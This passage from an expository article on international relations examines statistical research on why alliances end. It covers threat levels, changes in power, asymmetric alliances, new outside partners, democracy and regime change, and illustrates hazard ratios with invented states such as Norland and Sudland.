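| Vesten | Major power | No | 0.76 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Merova | Neighbour | No | 0.90 | 0.05 | No, similar policy |
| Sudland | Neighbour | Yes | 0.70 | 0.03 | No, ally |

Norland's threat level is 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, so the states it might fear hold 16% of the world's capabilities. In 1908 Ostria loses a war and its score drops from 0.04 to 0.01. Norland's threat level falls by 19% to 0.13, which is too small a change to count as a decline on this measure, although Norland's main enemy has collapsed. Even if Ostria had vanished, the fall would have been only 25%.

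Now suppose that in 1910 Vesten's S score rises from 0.76 to 0.78. Vesten drops out of the sum, and the threat level falls to 0.01, which is 94% below its starting point. This small change in foreign policy lowers the measure far more than the defeat of the country the alliance was aimed at.

The measure covers most of what Walt means by threat. The list of neighbours accounts for distance, the CINC scores measure power, and the S scores are a proxy for intentions. But the measure does not distinguish forces built for attack from those built for defence. It also requires a decline in threat for only one member, so an alliance would count as less threatened if Sudland had become safer while the danger to Norland had doubled.

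New alliances also affect the measure. If Norland signs a pact with Vesten, Vesten stops counting as a threat. Leeds and Savun's model includes a separate predictor for new outside alliances, but it equals 1 only in the year of signing. If Norland leaves Sudland three years later, the break can appear to result from a lower threat when the real cause was a better partner.

### What the estimates show

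Leeds and Savun's main result is that the hazard of premature termination rises by 62% after a decline in threat. Their separate models for violation and renegotiation give less clear results.

| Type of ending | Cases in sample | Coefficient (standard error) | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | 180 | 0.485 (0.182) | 1.62 | 1.14 to 2.32 |
| Violation | 105 | 0.317 (0.245) | 1.37 | 0.85 to 2.22 |
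| Renegotiation | 75 | 0.514 (0.285) | 1.67 | 0.96 to 2.92 |

The estimate for violation is not statistically significant, and the one for renegotiation is significant only at the lenient 10% level. This does not show that a declining threat matters for one kind of ending and not the other, because the two coefficients differ by 0.197, which is less than either standard error. The combined model gives a firmer result largely because it includes more endings.

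Renegotiation is also hard to use as a test of Walt's argument. Allies who feel safer should want to promise each other less, but the new agreement contained weaker obligations in only 39 of the 75 renegotiated cases, and stronger ones in the rest. In another analysis that counted only the weaker agreements as endings, Leeds and Savun found results more like those for violation, but they were wary of drawing conclusions from so few cases and gave no separate estimate for threat.

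The bigger problem is that the result depends on the 30% threshold. Leeds and Savun tried thresholds from 10% to 50%, and the coefficient was positive at all of them but statistically significant only at 30%. They preferred a fairly high threshold because threat levels are so volatile that a low one would classify most cases as having changed. They also noted that the standard errors were smallest at 30%.

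A p-value assumes that the researcher chose the test before seeing the results. The coefficient and standard error at 30% imply a p-value of about 0.008. If 30% was one of five thresholds tested, ten points apart, a strict correction would multiply the p-value by five, to about 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 cutoff.

The lack of significance at the other thresholds is harder to interpret. A real effect could lose significance at lower thresholds, which count trivial changes as declines, and at higher ones, which leave fewer alliances in the declining group. The effect at 30% could also be partly luck. Knowing the size of the other coefficients would help to separate these explanations, but Leeds and Savun report only their sign.

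Leeds and Savun call their measure "quite approximate and probably very noisy" and regard the result as some support for the hypothesis. Random errors in classifying alliances would tend to shrink the estimated effect, so the true increase could be larger than 62%. However, errors caused by new alliances are not random and could inflate the estimate. In a study mainly about political regimes, Erik Gartzke and Alex Weisiger found no significant effect of threats from third parties. The evidence that a declining threat shortens alliances is suggestive, but much weaker than one would expect from how intuitive the argument is.

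### Treaties that governments allow to lapse

The result may be weak because the main model censors treaties that the allies let expire, although some of these are endings Walt had in mind. Leeds and Savun say that fulfilled alliances usually end because the situation they were written for no longer exists.

An effect of threat should therefore have been easy to find in their separate model of fulfilment, but threat was not significant there. They took the model's results as a sign that premature termination has different causes from fulfilment. That conclusion is puzzling in the case of threat, because if these alliances ended when the danger had passed, a good measure of danger ought to predict when they ended.

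The small number of fulfilled alliances may be enough to explain the result. With 47 endings instead of 180, the main model's standard error would rise to about 0.36, so only an estimated hazard ratio of roughly 2 or more would have been significant at the 5% level. If the true ratio were 1.62, a study of this size would fail to detect it at that level nearly three times out of four.

The measure may also have missed the relevant threat, as it missed the fall of Ostria in the example. And many of the treaties may have expired because one member came to see them as a poor bargain, which can happen even if the enemy has not weakened.

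Counting lapsed treaties as endings would bring the test closer to Walt's claim, which is about whether alliances end rather than whether a member breaks them early. But the test should still exclude alliances in which a member lost its independence, because that is most likely to happen when the threat is high. Those cases could offset the alliances that ended because the threat was low.

### When a war ends or the enemy is defeated

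Researchers can test the argument without an elaborate index of threat by looking at when wars end. Bennett's 1997 study included a test of whether alliances were more likely to end in a five-year period in which a war also ended.

Bennett grouped explanations based on threat and military strength under the capability-aggregation model, in which states ally to combine their forces against a danger. His results gave some support to one of the model's hypotheses, but another variable had a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. Bennett took this as a sign that the model might be flawed. The result could also be due to how he identified threatening states, especially if alliances deter disputes.

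Even a clear link between the end of a war and the end of an alliance would be hard to interpret, because a variable that records only that a war has ended does not distinguish alliances that became unnecessary from alliances that failed. Victory removes the danger, but defeat may leave the enemy stronger than before. Walt gives examples of states that changed sides because they expected to lose, such as Romania during the Second World War.

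The cleanest test would compare alliances whose treaties named an enemy that had been defeated with those whose named enemy was still strong. Neither Bennett nor Leeds and Savun analyzed these alliances separately, although Leeds and Savun had 90 cases in which the treaty named a threat. If 59% of those ended prematurely, as in the whole sample, there would be about 53 endings to study, and only some would have followed an enemy's defeat.

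## Changes in power and the arrival of other partners

An alliance can lose its value when a member grows stronger or weaker, or finds a better partner, even if the enemy is as dangerous as before. The effect of a change in power should depend on what the allies were giving each other. Political scientists have two main accounts of that exchange, which differ most over alliances between a major power and a minor one.

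### Pooled strength

In the capability-aggregation model, allies pool their forces, so each member promises to fight for the other and gets the same promise in return.

A simple formula shows how a change in one member's strength affects the bargain. Assume a state's chance of defending itself successfully is its side's strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. Suppose the invented state Norland has a strength of 4, its ally Sudland has 3, and their common enemy has 6. Norland's chance is 4/10 (40%) if it fights alone and 7/13 (54%) if Sudland joins in, so the alliance adds 14 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger Norland.

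| Norland's strength | Norland's gain from the alliance | Sudland's gain from the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 2 | 20 points | 12 points |
| Stays at 4 | 14 points | 21 points |
| Rises to 8 | 8 points | 31 points |

If each government considers the burdens of the alliance equivalent to 13 points, both want it at the start. Sudland has a reason to leave if Norland weakens, and Norland has a reason to leave if it grows stronger. Leeds and Savun use similar reasoning to predict that a shift in either direction will endanger an alliance. They add that a weakened state may also want to leave, because it is less likely to win any war its ally drags it into.

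In each of these cases, however, the member that still benefits gains enough to compensate the other. Norland's growth raises Sudland's gain to 31 points, so Sudland could offer Norland something else it wants, such as a naval base. Alliances whose members can compensate each other in this way should be able to survive many changes in power.

### Security in return for concessions

James Morrow's 1991 article *Alliances and Asymmetry* centres on concessions of this kind. He distinguished security, a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it likes, from autonomy, its freedom to try to change those it dislikes. A state can gain autonomy from influence over an ally's policies, or from a foreign base that lets it project force further from home. Morrow called an alliance asymmetric if one member gains security and the other gains autonomy. In these alliances a major power usually protects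 a minor one, so statistical studies tend to identify them by the members' power.

On this account, major powers ally with states that could add little to their strength in a war because they can get bases or policy concessions in return. According to *Trade and asymmetric alliances*, powerful states also use such alliances to protect their trade from interference by other countries or from conflict inside the partner country.

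Morrow expected asymmetric alliances to outlast symmetric ones, partly because the minor power's contribution, such as the use of a harbour, does not depend on its strength. If the minor power's army shrinks by a third, the major power can still use the harbour, and the minor power's protection changes little because its ally provides most of it. In a symmetric alliance, a change in either member's strength forces the two to renegotiate how they divide the benefits, and they may fail to agree.

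The stronger member's power should still matter. Morrow expected a state to demand more autonomy from its ally when its own power grows, and to demand more from its ally when the ally's power declines. The two accounts therefore imply different expectations for an alliance between a major and a minor power.

| Change | If the allies pool strength | If they trade security for concessions |
|---|---|---|
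| Minor power grows | It needs its ally less | Little effect |
| Minor power declines | It contributes less | Little effect |
| Major power grows | It needs its ally less | It demands more concessions |
| Major power declines | It contributes less | Its protection is worth fewer concessions |

Japan's alliance with the United States fits Morrow's account only in part. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* describes the original exchange as Japanese bases for American protection. Since then, Japan has increased its military spending in every decade except the 2000s and has taken on wider duties. The allies' 1978 defence cooperation guidelines dealt with an attack on Japan. The 1997 guidelines added crises in the surrounding area, and the 2015 guidelines covered responses to an attack on another country.

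The area covered by American bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, although a stronger Japan might have been expected to ask for some of them back. Miyaoka suggests this is partly because the bases also protect Japan, since an attack would probably involve American troops from the start. If so, hosting them is less of a concession than Morrow's model assumes. The alliance has lasted, as Morrow would have predicted, but Japan's growing strength did change what it contributes.

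### Three statistical tests

Morrow tested his argument on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, 88 of them symmetric and 76 asymmetric. The asymmetric alliances lasted longer on average in both the nineteenth and the twentieth century. He also found that alliances were more likely to end during five-year periods in which the members' power was changing.

Bennett thought that earlier studies had left out too many factors, because none had tested the rival theories against each other. If asymmetric alliances also tended to face more persistent threats, for example, a study that ignored threat would attribute its effect to asymmetry. *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* therefore covered threats, changes in capabilities, the exchange between large and small allies, domestic politics and the age of the alliance in a single analysis of 207 alliances.

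Bennett found that key elements of the security-autonomy model had the expected effects, but Leeds and Savun report that his analysis did not support Morrow's finding that asymmetric alliances last longer. The part it did support was therefore probably the effect of changing capabilities. Leeds and Savun also report that Bennett found no support for a related hypothesis about shifts in power between the allies and their enemies.

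Leeds and Savun recorded a change in power if either member's CINC score, its share of world capabilities, had risen or fallen by more than 10% since the year the alliance began. They counted alliances between a major and a minor power as asymmetric, and these made up 47% of their sample. The table gives their hazard ratios for these two predictors and for new outside alliances, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

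| Predictor | Premature termination | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in a member's power | 1.88 (1.18 to 2.99) | 2.54 (1.39 to 4.65) | 1.30 (0.64 to 2.65) |
| Asymmetric alliance | 0.46 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.67) | 0.54 (0.32 to 0.93) |
| New outside alliance | 3.26 (2.33 to 4.56) | 2.19 (1.45 to 3.29) | 6.20 (3.44 to 11.19) |

A change in power raises the hazard of premature termination by 88%. In the published version of the study, Leeds and Savun again conclude that governments are more likely to break an alliance after a change in power or a new outside alliance.

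A change in power seems to have a larger effect on violation than on renegotiation, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The two coefficients differ by 0.67, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.48 if the estimates are independent.

### Why the studies disagree about asymmetry

The findings may disagree because Bennett studied how long alliances last, whereas Leeds and Savun studied whether members end them early. Of the 260 endings in Leeds and Savun's data, 80 (31%) were fulfilments or losses of independence. A major power's protection may do little to stop a treaty from ending on schedule, and asymmetry did not significantly predict fulfilment in Leeds and Savun's separate model.

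By a rough calculation, if asymmetry had no effect on those 80 endings but multiplied the hazard of premature termination by 0.46, a study that counted every ending would find a hazard ratio of about 0.6. That effect would be weaker and harder to detect, but still large, so the choice of outcome probably explains only part of the disagreement.

The studies also covered different alliances. Leeds and Savun used newer data, included only bilateral alliances and left out pure nonaggression pacts. The definition of asymmetry may matter too. Morrow ranked superpowers above other major powers, so he could treat an American alliance with France as asymmetric. Leeds and Savun had only two ranks and would treat a bilateral alliance between two major powers as symmetric.

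The five-year periods are a less likely explanation, because Leeds and Savun's measure of asymmetry depends on who the members were at the signing and does not change from year to year. Bennett's other predictors may be more important, since the separate effect of asymmetry would shrink if they accounted for some of the durability that Morrow had attributed to it. Bennett could also have failed to confirm the effect because his estimate was imprecise, as a study of 207 alliances can easily miss a moderate effect.

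Leeds and Savun's result is good evidence that members break asymmetric alliances less often, but it does not confirm Morrow's explanation for this. A minor power may stay because it has no other protector available, or because it fears what its protector would do if it left. Morrow's more distinctive prediction is that a change in the weaker member's power should matter less in an asymmetric alliance than in a symmetric one.

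Leeds and Savun's model cannot test this because it assumes that a change in power multiplies the hazard by the same factor in symmetric and asymmetric alliances. It also treats a change in the minor power's strength the same as a change in the major power's. A better test would estimate separate effects for each member and each kind of alliance, but there might be too few cases for that. Judging from the hazard ratio and the share of asymmetric alliances in the sample, perhaps 50 or 60 of the 180 premature terminations were in asymmetric alliances.

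### Who leaves, and in which direction power moved

Leva argues in *The Weaker Voice in Asymmetric Alliances* that researchers have paid too little attention to which member ends an asymmetric alliance, and especially to minor powers that give up a major power's protection. Egypt renounced its alliance with Britain in 1951 because it wanted more independence. Iraq, another of Britain's minor allies, instead negotiated a new agreement in 1955 that improved its position in the region.

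Leva explains the difference by how the major power responds to demands for more autonomy. If it makes concessions, the minor ally has a reason to stay. If it insists on its existing privileges, the ally may decide that protection is not worth accepting them. The same contrast appears in the 1980s, when New Zealand left its alliance with the United States and Australia strengthened its own ties with Washington. Leva's argument rests on these four cases, which are enough to show that minor powers sometimes leave but not how often they do.

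A minor power can become dissatisfied with an alliance without growing stronger, if its government values independence more than the government that signed the treaty did. CINC scores do not measure that change, which makes the effects of power shifts harder to interpret.

Leeds and Savun's power variable also combines rises with declines. If declines tripled the hazard, rises had no effect, and the two were equally common, the combined estimate would be close to 2, not far from the 1.88 that Leeds and Savun found. It would also be close to 2 if rises tripled the hazard and declines had no effect. Researchers could find out which matters by using separate variables for rises and declines. A government worried about losing an ally would then know whether to watch for partners in decline or partners that no longer need help.

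Small states also cross the 10% threshold much more easily than major powers do. A state with 0.1% of the world's capabilities crosses it with a change of 0.01 percentage points, while a major power with 15% has to gain or lose 1.5 points, which is 150 times as much. A shift that large could alter the balance between two blocs, but the small state's change might only reflect a revised estimate of its steel production.

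A small state can cross the threshold even if its own capabilities stay the same. If total capabilities in the rest of the world grow by 12%, its share falls by about 11%. Leeds and Savun defend the relative measure by arguing that alliances provide security against other states, so what matters is a member's position relative to possible enemies. This is a good reason to use shares, but a share of the world total also falls when a distant country industrialises, even if that country threatens neither ally.

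Small changes in power that make no difference to the allies would usually bias the estimated effect towards zero. War could bias it upwards. CINC scores include military measures, so a state's score rises when it mobilises and may fall sharply when it is defeated. War can also end alliances for reasons other than a change in power, such as a dispute over whether a member has to fight. Leeds and Savun's model has no predictor for war, so some of the 88% increase may be due to wars that both changed the members' power and ended their alliances.

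The result held at every threshold Leeds and Savun tried, from 5% to 30%, whereas their finding on external threat was significant only at 30%. These checks overlap, since a state whose share has doubled crosses every threshold, but they make it unlikely that the result depends on a lucky choice of threshold. If larger changes in power are more likely to end alliances, the hazard ratio should also rise with the threshold. Reporting the ratio at each threshold would show whether it does.

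### When a new partner appears

A state may leave an alliance because better partners become available, even if its own power and its enemies stay the same. If it signs a treaty with another country, it may be unable to coordinate its policies with both allies, or may decide that the new one provides all the protection it needs. The new partner can even be the enemy, since a government at war may try to split the opposing coalition by offering one member a separate deal.

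In Leeds and Savun's model, the hazard of premature termination is 226% higher in a year when either member forms an alliance with an outside state. This is the largest effect in the model, but it applies only to that year. With the earlier invented baseline of 3% a year, one new outside alliance lowers the chance of avoiding premature termination for ten years from 74% to 69%. A change in power has a smaller hazard ratio, but if it is present from the first year onwards, it lowers that chance to 57% because it applies in all ten years.

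Leeds and Savun also warn that the size of the effect is "probably misleading", because some governments look for a new partner after deciding to leave the old one. In those cases, the new treaty did not cause the departure. They think the estimate probably combines these cases with ones in which the new treaty did lead a government to leave.

The difference between renegotiation and violation is a further reason to doubt that new partners mainly replace old ones. If they did, new outside alliances should have a stronger link to violation. A new outside alliance multiplies the hazard of renegotiation by 6.20 but the hazard of violation by only 2.19. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the two coefficients differ by nearly three times the approximate standard error of the difference.

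A new partner may instead give a state more bargaining power. Leeds and Savun suggest that a credible threat to leave can persuade an ally to accept different terms, and the threat is more credible if the state already has another partner. The two states would then replace the old alliance with a renegotiated one.

Growing danger could produce the same pattern, because a government that expects a war may sign treaties with new partners and strengthen its existing treaties in the same year. This may have happened fairly often, since the new agreement had stronger obligations in 36 of the 75 renegotiated cases. Leeds and Savun's model includes a predictor for a decline in external threat but none for an increase, so renegotiations caused by growing danger would look like effects of the new alliances.

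Some of the link between new outside alliances and termination might come from counting the same event as both. If two allies sign a joint pact with a third country, each has formed a new alliance with an outside state, and the pact may also replace their old treaty. If the coders did not exclude such cases, researchers could test their effect by dropping new alliances that include both original members.

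### Separating cause from preparation

Yearly data cannot show which event came first when a state renounces a treaty and finds a new ally in the same year. Leeds and Savun knew at least the month of every signing and ending in their sample, so they could compare the number of new alliances signed in the twelve months before an ending with the number signed in the twelve months after.

If most new alliances were signed after the old ones ended, they could not have caused most of the endings, although the promise of a treaty might have. Even if most were signed before, that order would not show that they caused the endings, because a careful government that has decided to leave an alliance will find a new ally first. Suppose Norland's cabinet decides in January 1907 to leave its alliance with Sudland, approaches another country in June, signs a treaty with it in November 1908 and renounces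 the old alliance a month later. Someone who knew only the treaty dates might conclude that the new partner caused the break, although the cabinet had decided to leave before approaching that country.

A researcher would need to know when the government first decided to leave and when it first discussed an alliance with the new partner. Cabinet minutes and diplomatic correspondence sometimes contain both dates. If the decision regularly came before those discussions, the new alliance would be mostly preparation for leaving. If governments were content with their allies until an offer arrived, the offer would be a more plausible cause of their leaving.

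Researchers could also look for partners that became available for reasons unrelated to the alliance. For example, a revolution in a distant country might make its government willing to ally with states it had previously refused. Researchers could then compare alliances whose members gained this option with similar alliances whose members did not. If the first group ended sooner, the members' earlier wish to leave could not easily explain the difference. But the revolution would have to leave the alliance's other circumstances unchanged, and an event large enough to create new partners may also change the threats that states face.

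### Back-up alliances

A new alliance can also be insurance against losing an existing one. Between 1920 and 1927, France made defence agreements with Belgium, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia. It wanted all of them as partners at the same time, so the 1926 agreement with Romania was hardly a sign that France was about to abandon Poland. Under Leeds and Savun's variable, Romania would still count as a new partner outside the alliance with Poland.

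In a University of Chicago master's thesis, *Overlapping Alliances and the Risk of Interstate Conflict*, Huang (2025) studied what leads states to create such back-ups. The thesis covers 199 states from 1960 to 2000 and uses a statistical network model to estimate what makes a new tie likely, given existing ties. States that could expect to lose power were more likely to form extra defence ties, as were states with a heavy military spending burden.

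Huang argues that each further increase in a declining state's army costs more than the last, while the cost of another ally rises more slowly. Beyond a certain point, finding allies is cheaper than continuing to rearm. A declining state may therefore add partners while keeping the ones it has.

This would mean that two of Leeds and Savun's predictors are connected. If a decline in power leads a state to sign a new alliance, and the new alliance leads it to drop an old one, the decline indirectly causes the old alliance to end. A model that holds new alliances constant excludes this indirect effect from its estimate for power, so the 88% increase could understate the total effect. But the indirect effect would be small if declining states keep their old allies when they sign new alliances.

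Huang's thesis estimates how back-ups affect the risk of military disputes, not whether they make alliances end sooner. It finds a higher risk of disputes when at least one of the back-up treaties involves deep commitments. To study termination, a researcher could record how many other defence partners each member has in every year of an alliance, instead of using a variable that returns to zero the year after a signing. If back-ups make it easier to leave, the hazard of termination should stay higher as long as they exist. If it rises only around the year of the signing, the new treaty is more likely to be part of a switch the government had already planned.

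## Regime type, regime change and new leaders

In 1955 Iraq's monarchy renegotiated its alliance with Britain instead of renouncing it. Army officers overthrew the king in 1958, and in 1959 the new republic withdrew from the Baghdad Pact, a regional alliance that included Britain. Iraq was about as strong as before, but its new leaders wanted a different foreign policy.

Political scientists distinguish three domestic causes of alliance termination. Regime type is the kind of government a state has, such as a democracy or a military dictatorship. It often stays the same throughout an alliance, so it can help explain why some alliances last longer than others, but not why one ended in a particular year. A regime change alters the institutions of government, as when a coup abolishes the parliament. A new leader can also take office under the same institutions, as after an ordinary election.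 The Iraqi revolution replaced both the institutions and the leader, so that case alone can't show which mattered.

### Why a democracy might keep its promises

Writers have long doubted that democracies can make lasting commitments. Harrison's master's thesis, *Are Democracies More or Less Likely to Abrogate Alliances?* (2013), cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that elections changed the American government too often for a consistent foreign policy. An ally that signs a treaty with one president has to rely on the next one to honor it, and that president may have campaigned against it.

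Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, argued that the values and institutions of liberal democracies should make their commitments more durable. Leeds and Savun give several possible reasons. A democratic leader usually needs the consent of other bodies, which makes it difficult to change policy abruptly. Treaties may also become part of domestic law, and democracies depend heavily on respect for the law.

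Voters may also have a reason to remove a leader who breaks an agreement. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* analyses this idea with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. In the model, foreign governments punish the leader who cheated, rather than the country, by refusing to cooperate until that leader leaves office. Citizens can therefore restore cooperation by choosing someone else.

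Suppose cooperation with an ally is worth 10 to a country's citizens, and they lose it if they keep a leader who has broken an agreement. If they can remove the leader by voting, at a loss of 2, they gain by doing so. If removal takes an uprising, at a loss of 50, they are better off keeping the leader and going without the cooperation. Leaders who want to stay in office therefore have more reason to keep agreements when citizens can vote them out. On this account, the ease of replacing democratic leaders, which worried Tocqueville, makes their promises more credible.

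The argument holds only if voters notice the broken agreement and care about it more than about issues such as taxes. Harrison notes that several scholars have questioned whether leaders suffer politically at home for breaking agreements.

### How long democratic alliances last

Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than mixed alliances or alliances between nondemocracies. William Reed extended and cross-checked the study in 1997 and supported its conclusion. Bennett's study of 207 alliances, from the same year, also supported it.

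All three studies measured how long alliances lasted, which is a poor guide to whether members broke their promises. Leeds and Savun therefore tested whether democracies were less likely to be in alliances that ended in violation. They used the Polity dataset, which scores each country's institutions every year on separate 11-point scales of democracy and autocracy. They counted a member as democratic if it scored six or higher on the democracy scale both when the alliance began and in the year under study.

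The table gives their hazard ratios for democratic members and for changes in political institutions, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Predictor | Premature termination | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each democratic member | 0.56 (0.38 to 0.84) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.77) | 0.88 (0.47 to 1.66) |
| Change in a member's institutions | 1.53 (1.06 to 2.23) | 1.76 (1.04 to 2.96) | 1.15 (0.66 to 2.01) |

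Each democratic member lowers the hazard of violation by 55%, so two lower it by 79%. The estimated hazard ratio for renegotiation is close to 1, which fits the theory because allies who agree on new terms have not broken a promise.

The 79% figure depends on the assumption that a second democratic member reduces the hazard by the same proportion as the first, because the model estimates a single ratio from all the alliances. Only 7% of the sample, or about 21 alliances, had two democratic members, while 29% had one.

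A theory about individual governments would instead lead us to expect each democratic member to lower an alliance's risk of termination. Either member can break a bilateral alliance, so the alliance's risk is roughly the sum of the risks that each member will break it. If a nondemocracy broke an alliance at a rate of 2% a year and a democracy at 0.4%, the rate would be 4% for two nondemocracies, 2.4% for a mixed pair and 0.8% for two democracies. The first democracy would lower the rate by 40%, and the second would lower the remaining rate by 67%. A mixed alliance would remain fairly fragile because its nondemocratic member could still leave, which would also explain why Gaubatz found that mixed alliances were less durable than democratic ones. Leeds and Savun could have checked this by estimating separate effects for one and two democracies, although the estimate for two would have been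 imprecise because it would have relied on 21 alliances.

### Institutions or a shared identity

Alliances between democracies might also last because the members develop a common identity of the kind Walt described. Such an identity takes time to develop, so if it were the main reason, democracy should make little difference in an alliance's second year and much more in its thirtieth. Domestic institutions, on the other hand, restrain leaders from the day they sign, so their effect should appear from the start.

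Box-Steffensmeier, Reiter and Zorn used this reasoning in their 2003 article on hazards that change over time. They found that the effect of democracy on the duration of alliances stayed constant as the alliances aged, and took this as evidence for institutions over a growing shared identity. Leeds and Savun's model of violation points the same way, since the effect of democracy passed their test for constant effects. (It failed that test in their model of renegotiation.)

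The ratio of termination risk between democratic and nondemocratic alliances could stay constant even if democratic allies' shared identity were growing. If many nondemocratic alliances are fragile and end early, those that survive are unusually sturdy, which narrows the gap in risk. A growing shared identity would widen that gap, so the two effects could cancel out. Leeds and Savun's check for unmeasured differences between alliances makes this less likely in their data.

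The explanations also differ on whether one democracy is enough to make an alliance last longer. Leaders who answer to voters and a legislature should be slower to break a treaty even when the ally is a dictatorship, whereas a shared democratic identity requires two democracies. Separate estimates for alliances with one democracy and with two would therefore help to distinguish the explanations, but not decisively. Each member's risk of breaking the treaty adds to the alliance's overall risk, so accountability alone would also make an alliance between two democracies much safer than a mixed one.

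### When democracies become common

If a shared identity does matter, its effect may depend on how many states share it. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Fading Friendships*, argue that countries are more likely to act on a common identity when it is rare. In their account, democracy gave states a strong reason to ally when most governments were hostile to it. Once democracies are common, a state can choose among many democratic partners, and other interests and disagreements become more important.

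They explored the argument with a computer simulation in which democracies and autocracies propose alliances to one another. Each actor accepts or rejects a proposal based on the policies that would result, without considering whether a better offer might come later. They then compared the argument with historical data on which pairs of states were allied. They conclude that as democracy spreads, the ties between democratic allies weaken relative to other common interests. Pairs of democracies became more likely to be allied over time, but their preference for each other over other partners declined.

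Gartzke and Weisiger model whether an alliance exists, not when it ends, so their finding is not direct evidence about termination. Suppose that each year 1% of unallied pairs of states form an alliance and 4% of allied pairs end theirs. The share of pairs with an alliance will settle at 20%, where new alliances replace those that end. If states form alliances half as often or end them twice as often, the share will fall to 11%. A study of which pairs are allied could find the same decline in either case.

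Democracies may therefore have become less eager to sign treaties with each other but no more willing to break the ones they have. Researchers could test this by estimating whether the effect of democratic membership on violation weakens as the share of democracies in the world rises. Leeds and Savun's sample would be poorly suited to this test because it contains no alliances signed after 1989 and so covers few of the years when democracies were most numerous.

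### Conduct in war and peaceful neighbourhoods

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reject the inference that states whose alliances last longer are more reliable allies. Governments sign treaties to make their promises more credible, so a formal alliance is most useful to states whose informal promises are not very credible. Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that democracies are such states because voters need time and effort to learn about policy, organised interest groups have an advantage over everyone else, and each new government may favour different groups from the last. Democracies may therefore keep formal alliances because they need them more, and still be worse at honouring them.

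They therefore measured reliability by whether states intervened in their allies' wars, and their results suggest that democracies are less reliable. This does not directly contradict Leeds and Savun's finding, because a state can keep a treaty in force and still stay out when its ally is attacked, as Kenya did. If democracies choose more cautious commitments, as *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds) argues, they will also more often be free to stay out of a war without breaking a promise.

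Harrison also looked only at treaties that a war or crisis had tested. He counted an alliance as abrogated if one member invoked the treaty and the other failed to meet its obligations. Using data from 1816 to 1991, he found little evidence that democracies behaved differently from other states. His definition fits a threatened government's concerns better than a count of all violations does, but it excludes states that denounce their treaties in peacetime.

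Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, argue that democracies could look reliable without being so, because their allies seldom call on them to fight and they have few occasions to break a promise. Many democracies are in regions, above all Western Europe, that have settled their main territorial disputes. Peace may also help to produce democracy, because a state without dangerous neighbours can spend less on its army and has less reason to concentrate power. After accounting for the geopolitical environment, Nieman and Gibler find that democracies are about as reliable as other regimes. They also point to 1938, when democratic institutions did not stop France from abandoning Czechoslovakia.

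This objection applies to part of Leeds and Savun's result. Their model includes the decline in threat since the alliance was signed, but not how dangerous the members' surroundings were to begin with. Two alliances with steady threat levels have the same value on this variable, even if one is in a quiet region and the other is surrounded by disputed borders. If democracies are more common in quiet regions, the estimated effect of democracy may include some of the effect of peaceful surroundings. Adding the level of threat as a separate predictor would be a simple check, since Leeds and Savun had already calculated it for every member in every year.

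Peaceful surroundings less obviously explain violations that happen in peacetime, when a government denounces a treaty though no ally has asked it to fight. Dividing the 105 violations into those that followed a call for help and those that did not would show how much of the democratic advantage depends on democracies never having been asked for help.

### When a regime changes

A regime change could threaten an alliance even if the new regime is no less trustworthy than the old one. Leaders adopt policies that help them stay in power, and institutions determine whose support they need. A king who depends on landowners may value an alliance with another monarchy that a parliament elected by city workers would not. The state's allies may also reconsider, since a government that was willing to help protect a fellow monarchy might not want to defend the revolutionaries who overthrew it.

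The statistical evidence that regime change ends alliances was mixed before Leeds and Savun. Randolph Siverson and Harvey Starr found in 1994 that regime changes tended to go with changes in a state's set of alliances, but they did not test termination directly, since that set also changes when a state signs a new treaty and keeps its old ones. Bennett did test termination and found no statistically significant effect of regime change.

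Leeds and Savun recorded a change in institutions if either member's democracy or autocracy score had moved by at least two points since the alliance began. Such a change raises the hazard of premature termination by 53%. With the invented baseline of 3% a year, a change that happened at the start would lower the chance of avoiding premature termination for ten years from 74% to 63%. The confidence interval for the increase in hazard runs from 6% to 123%, so the effect may be slight or quite large. Thresholds of one and three points led to the same conclusion.

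Leeds and Savun's findings may differ from Bennett's partly because Bennett looked for a regime change and an alliance's end in the same five-year period, while Leeds and Savun measured change since the signing. Bennett also studied duration in general, whereas Leeds and Savun treated treaties that expired on schedule as censored.

That second difference is hard to assess because Leeds and Savun do not report whether a change in institutions made fulfilment more or less likely, although it was one of only two significant predictors in their separate model of fulfilment. If new regimes also let treaties lapse more often, the 53% figure understates how much a regime change endangers an alliance. If new regimes let treaties lapse less often, the two effects would partly offset each other in a study that combined all endings, and Bennett could have missed the effect for that reason.

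The two-point measure counts a dictatorship that moves from zero to two on the democracy scale the same as one that becomes a full democracy. The data lack scores for periods of transition, when a new government might be most likely to denounce old treaties. A country under foreign occupation scores zero on both scales, so an occupied dictatorship appears to have changed its institutions. Some of the estimated effect could therefore come from war.

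Regime type and regime change also overlap in the model. If a democracy collapses into dictatorship, the model records both the loss of a democratic member and a change in institutions. Together, the two coefficients imply that the alliance's hazard of violation rises to almost four times its previous level. If a dictatorship becomes a democracy, the hazard rises by 76%, because the model records the change in institutions but does not count the new democracy as a democratic member. Leeds and Savun count a member as democratic only if it was a democracy at the signing, which keeps the two causes separate in the data. Their result for democracies therefore covers only treaties that a democratic government signed, and may not apply to a new democracy that inherits a dictator's treaties.

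### New leaders and the groups behind them

Most new leaders take office without any change in institutions. If Norland's old president relied on coastal merchants who traded with Sudland, and the successor relies on inland farmers who compete with Sudland's exports, the alliance may lose its domestic support even though Norland's constitution is the same. A successor who also relies on the merchants has no such reason to abandon it. On this view, a new leader matters to the alliance when the leader's supporters have changed.

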